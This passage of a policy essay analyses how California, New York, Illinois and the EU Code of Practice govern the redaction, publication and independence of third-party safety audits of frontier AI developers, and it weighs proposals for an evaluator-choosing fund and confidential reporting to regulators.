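In California and New York, the rules on redaction cover only what the developer writes. The developer must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk and, with each new model, summarise its risk assessments, their results and the role of outside evaluators. ZwillGen, another law firm, lists the grounds on which developers in California may redact these documents, and PolicyRisk, a site that tracks legislation, adds that they must explain what they removed. In New York, the developer must describe the "character and justification" of each redaction as far as the reason for secrecy allows, and keep the unredacted text for five years.

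An evaluator who reaches an unfavourable opinion in either state can rely only on its contract. If that contract gives the developer an approval right like OpenAI's, neither state's law overrides it, so the developer can still block the report. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* reports that earlier drafts of New York's law included a third-party audit, which the final version omits.

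However, the developer would run a legal risk if it misrepresented the finding. New York forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, except those a developer made reasonably and in good faith. A developer would probably break this rule if it wrote that "outside experts tested the model" but omitted that they thought it could help someone build a biological weapon. But the state's attorney general would first have to learn about the finding, which the evaluator has usually promised to keep secret.

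State officials receive some information that the public doesn't. Large developers in both states must regularly send them summaries of the catastrophic risks from models they use internally, and all frontier developers must report critical safety incidents. Incident reports in California are exempt from public records requests, according to Davis Wright Tremaine (2025). But the developer writes all these documents, so they give officials no independent check.

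The EU Code goes further and requires signatories to have qualified, independent outsiders evaluate a model for systemic risks before release. A signatory may skip this if the model is at least about as safe as one it has already assessed, or if it searched early for evaluators, for example through a public call open for 20 business days, and found nobody suitable. If it found nobody, it must allow for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable.

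The signatory then sends the EU's AI Office a report on the model, redacted only where national security laws require it. The report must include any available reports by the signatory's outside evaluators, as far as existing duties of confidentiality permit. That condition is a weakness, because a developer whose contract makes every result confidential could argue that it must leave out the evaluator's report. The developer would still have to describe the evaluation, and the Commission can demand more information. The AI Office may therefore learn about an unfavourable finding, but only from the developer's description.

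For models already on the market, the Code, unlike any of the state laws, limits how long a developer can delay an evaluator's own publication. A signatory must give some independent evaluators free access and must not retaliate against them for publishing if they follow its disclosure policy. That policy may delay publication by at most 30 business days, unless publishing would materially increase the risk. Drug researchers at the University of California had a similar deadline, which would also be a good rule for tests before release.

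The EU's penalties are also far larger. For a company with €10 billion in turnover, 3% is €300 million, while a first violation in Illinois costs at most $1 million. But the Commission fines companies for breaking the AI Act, not the Code, so a developer can decline to sign the Code and try to show compliance another way.

### How the Illinois audit works

The auditor determines whether the developer complied with one section of the Illinois Act. That section requires a large developer to publish and follow a framework for catastrophic risk, report on new models, send summaries of risks from internal use to the state, and avoid misleading statements about risk. The duty to report safety incidents is in a different section, so the audit does not have to cover it.

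The auditor mainly checks whether the company kept its own promises. If a framework calls for a yearly test of biological risk, a developer that runs one each year passes, even if every biosecurity expert thinks it should test monthly. The ban on misleading statements may also require the auditor to judge whether the evidence supports the developer's claims, such as a claim that its safeguards make misuse very unlikely.

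Under the Illinois Act, the developer chooses the auditor, who must be competent and have experience working with experts on frontier model safety. Neither may have a financial interest in the other. The developer may pay a fee, but neither the payment nor its size may depend on the result. The Act does not define "financial interest". The phrase clearly covers shares, but whether it includes a large consulting contract is less clear. The Act also does not stop a developer from hiring the same friendly firm every year, or an auditor from taking a job with the developer soon after signing the report.

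The auditor gets access to all materials "reasonably necessary" for the work, including full versions of anything the developer published with redactions. This improves on voluntary evaluations, in which the developer can refuse access. However, the Act mentions materials but not interviews, so an auditor may still need the developer's permission to talk to staff. The developer may also require the auditor to work on its premises and may restrict note-taking and copying. These precautions can weaken a report before drafting begins.

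The auditor's report must contain:

- whether the developer substantially complied
- any material deviations, with the reasons for them and recommendations
- a detailed assessment of the developer's internal controls, including whether senior staff have real authority over compliance
- the names of the people who did the audit and any conflicts of interest
- the methods and the kinds of information the auditor reviewed
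- the lead auditor's signature, certifying the results

Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must publish it with "appropriate redactions", along with a high-level summary. It must also send the redacted report to the attorney general and to the state's emergency management agency.

### What a developer could do with a bad report

Under these rules, a developer can't lawfully withhold a finished report or rewrite its conclusion, but it can try to soften the report before the auditor finishes it and hide some of the reasons for the conclusion afterwards.

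Suppose a developer promises in its framework that the safety team will test every model before other employees use it. The auditor finds that 2,000 engineers used a new model for 19 days before it was tested, because the model's new memory system had broken the testing software. The auditor concludes in the report that the developer did not substantially comply.

The developer may remove the description of the memory system from the published report if the system is a trade secret. It has no good reason to remove the conclusion, because the words "did not substantially comply" reveal no secret. Illinois doesn't allow redactions to protect a developer's reputation or confidential business information that isn't a trade secret, although a developer may restrict the auditor's notes to protect such information.

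The 19-day figure is harder to classify. The developer might argue that competitors could use it to work out the development schedule. If the developer removes the figure, readers can't tell whether the lapse lasted one day or three months. State officials can't tell either, because the Act entitles them only to the redacted report, even on request. They would have to judge whether the redaction was necessary without knowing what it concealed.

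The Illinois General Assembly exempted any unredacted audit report in the state's possession from public records requests, so it evidently expected the state to hold full reports sometimes. But no provision requires a developer to hand one over. The developer must keep the full report for as long as a frontier model is in use, plus five years. The attorney general could presumably demand it in a lawsuit, though someone would first have to suspect that the redactions went too far.

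The auditor would know if the developer had misused its right to redact, but the Act doesn't expressly let auditors complain to the attorney general about a redaction. The developer may also impose confidentiality requirements on the auditor, who might then break a contract by warning the state. The Act's whistleblower protections cover employees who manage the risk of safety incidents, so one of the developer's safety staff could give the same warning.

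The Act also has no rules about drafts. A contract could let the developer read the auditor's draft and comment on its emphasis and tone, as OpenAI did in the Hugging Face investigation, and readers would never learn what changed. Letting the developer dictate the conclusion would be hard to reconcile with an "independent" audit that the lead auditor must certify. But a developer that expected a bad report could try to end the contract and hire another auditor. The Act doesn't require developers to disclose unfinished audits. It also sets no deadline for finishing an audit, and the 30 days begin only when the developer receives the report.

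The summary is another weak point, since most people will read nothing else and the developer publishes it without needing the auditor's approval. In the example, the developer might write that "the audit identified one timing issue, which we have fixed". The attorney general could challenge this summary because the ban on misleading statements applies to claims about compliance with the framework. The developer would reply that it had acted reasonably and in good faith.

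Only the attorney general can sue for penalties. Brundage and colleagues estimate, with great uncertainty, that a moderately thorough audit would cost $1 million or more, so skipping it could save a developer about as much as its first fine. The developer might also be fined for failing to publish and send the report, and the fine for each later violation can reach $3 million. But these fines are small for companies with revenue above $500 million, and fear of bad publicity will probably do more to make them comply.

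### What the government institutes disclose

The UK AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation test some models before release. Neither is a regulator, and the testing happens under voluntary agreements with developers. Neither institute appears to have published one, so the public doesn't know whether a developer may read a draft report, remove passages or block publication.

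The US institute announced agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI in August 2024, when it was still called the US AI Safety Institute. It said it would get access to major new models before and after release and give the companies feedback on safety, but it did not explain who would control publication. Later that year, the two institutes published joint reports on tests of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1. These reports show that publication is possible under the agreements, but they don't show who had to approve it.

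The institutes do not always name the models they test. In May 2024, the British institute reported results for five models identified only by colours, so readers could not tell which company's safeguards had failed. In September 2025, the American institute published a critical evaluation of named models from the Chinese company DeepSeek. It needed no permission, because anyone could download those models. This difference is consistent with developers having some control over tests that depend on their cooperation, but the British institute may have had its own reasons for hiding the names, and the US government has political reasons to criticise a Chinese company.

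Both institutes have good reasons to keep some results secret, particularly results about weapons. They could still publish the clause that determines whether a company can veto a report, because doing so wouldn't reveal anything about a model.

### Levels of assurance

Brundage and colleagues published their proposals six months before Illinois passed its law, and several of the proposals would fill gaps in that law. For example, they propose that every report should state, on a four-level scale, how much confidence readers can place in it.

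| Level | Duration | What the audit can detect | What it can miss | Rough cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Usually a few weeks | Dangerous abilities that standard tests reveal | Any deliberate concealment | $300,000 to $600,000 |
| 2 | Months | Careless practices and cherry-picked results | Sophisticated fraud | $1 million or more |
| 3 | Years, with continuous monitoring | Most concealment, including large undisclosed training runs | Collusion that compromises the monitoring itself | Several million dollars a year |
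| 4 | Continuous | Deliberate deception, including small hidden training runs | Evasion methods that the designers didn't know about | Several million dollars a year |

At level 1, auditors take much of what the company tells them on trust. The paper recommends this level as a minimum for all frontier developers and level 2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced. It describes levels 3 and 4 as not yet feasible. Illinois law doesn't specify a level, so two developers could both publish clean audits even if one auditor spent three weeks reading documents and the other spent six months checking them.

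The paper also proposes giving the auditor more control over what outsiders read. A company could publish a summary, but the auditor would attest that it was fair, which would address the "timing issue" in the example. An arbitrator or a standards body would settle disagreements about redactions. Where appropriate, the final record would include the company's objections to the draft and the auditor's response, much as government audits include comments from federal agencies.

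If a company refuses access without a good reason, Brundage and colleagues want the auditor to count the refusal against the company, which is called an adverse inference. Kalkar and colleagues would have the evaluator report that the evidence was insufficient. Kalkar's rule is fairer to a company with an honest reason, but a developer with something to hide would usually prefer "insufficient evidence" to a finding of failure. An adverse inference is therefore the better response once an arbitrator has rejected the company's reason.

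Brundage and colleagues also want audit firms not to depend on any one client for much of their income. They point out that other professions often treat a client as a threat to independence once it supplies 10% or 15% of a firm's fees. A similar limit may be impractical in AI, which has only a few large clients. They call for urgent work on other ways to pay auditors, with progress by the end of 2026. Illinois nonetheless chose a system in which the developer picks and pays its own auditor.

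### A fund that chooses the evaluator

Kalkar and colleagues would take that choice away from the developer. An independent verification organisation, as they use the term, is a licensed body of experts that assesses whether an AI system meets set criteria. It would get its work as follows:

1. A law requires AI companies to pay fees into a common fund.
2. When a system needs an evaluation, approved organisations submit plans that describe their questions, methods and the evidence they need.
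3. A committee without company members chooses among them. The company can object to a choice only if it can document a conflict of interest or a lack of qualifications.
4. The fund pays the evaluator for completing stages of the work. It pays nothing extra for a favourable result or for finding more failures.
5. The full report goes to the company and to a body that oversees the evaluators. If the company needs to correct something, the relevant regulator or court gets it too.
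6. The public gets a formal statement of what the evaluator assessed, the overall result and its limitations.

If the company disputes a technical finding, a panel of other evaluators reviews it. The fund also keeps a reserve for repeating tests, and neither the companies nor the original evaluator can veto its use.

The main argument for this design comes from the 2008 financial crisis. Banks paid credit rating agencies to rate their securities, and a bank that didn't get the top rating from one agency could go to another. Many securities backed by risky mortgages therefore got top ratings they didn't deserve. AI developers could shop for evaluators in the same way, and Illinois does little to stop them. Under the proposal, evaluators would win more work by impressing the committee, which would consider the quality of their past evaluations.

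One risk of the design is that whoever controls the committee would influence every evaluation, and a government could fill it with allies. The proposal therefore includes fixed terms for committee members and independent oversight of the fund. Speed is a more immediate problem. According to Kalkar and colleagues, leading developers release models about every two months, and a process of bids, assignment, testing and appeals could easily take longer. The authors also acknowledge that most of the bodies the design needs don't exist yet.

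Lawmakers have adopted only parts of the idea. In September 2026, California created an official status for verification organisations but didn't require developers to use them. A companion law requires AI auditors to register with the state by 2029. Connecticut will test up to five verification organisations and let companies use a successful verification as supporting evidence in civil cases, which gives companies a reason to look for a lenient verifier.

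A bill in Congress, the FRONTIER AI Act, would require assessments of very large developers every six months by federally licensed organisations. If it passed, Illinois could accept compliance with the federal law instead of its own law, provided the federal audits were at least substantially equivalent. A separate federal draft would override some state AI laws.

### Secrets, candour and the regulator's copy

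In Illinois, the public gets the auditor's own report with redactions, and the state gets no fuller version. Both papers propose giving the public only a summary or a formal statement, while letting an official body read the whole report.

Companies reasonably object that mandatory publication, as in the Illinois approach, could make audits worse. Engineers will give more guarded answers if they expect them to appear on the company's website. Managers may stop writing down doubts that an auditor could find, and the auditor may soften criticism that investors and opposing lawyers will read. Publication could also expose secrets even after careful redaction, because a competitor can combine details that look harmless separately. Kalkar and colleagues warn that too little protection for proprietary information would discourage companies from granting access.

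Nobody can yet measure the effect on candour, since the first Illinois audits are more than a year away. But audits could clearly lose useful information if companies became less candid. In METR's pilot review, Anthropic investigated one of its own answers, found that it might be wrong and told METR. A company that expected every such admission to be published might not have investigated as thoroughly.

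The usual reply is that a regulator can receive the full report while the public gets a shorter one. This protects secrets well. In the earlier example, the attorney general would see the 19 days and could decide whether the developer had a good reason to remove them, and competitors would learn nothing. Officials could leak the report or hackers could steal it, but Illinois already trusts officials with confidential reports of safety incidents.

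Confidential reporting to a regulator works less well for candour, because the regulator who reads the report can also punish the company. An engineer might well fear a confidential report to the attorney general more than a public one that names nobody. Sending every report to an oversight body, and only those that require correction to a regulator, would reduce this fear but not remove it, because the most serious admissions are the most likely to be passed on.

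Sending an audit report to a regulator can't replace publishing it. Officials may lack the expertise to understand the report, or may not act on it. If the public knows that an auditor found a serious failure, it can at least ask why nobody acted, even when the details stay secret.

Illinois could get most of the benefits of both approaches by amending its law before 2028. Developers would still publish the redacted report but would send the full one to the attorney general, and the auditor could tell the attorney general about any excessive redactions. The existing exemption from public records requests would keep the full report confidential.
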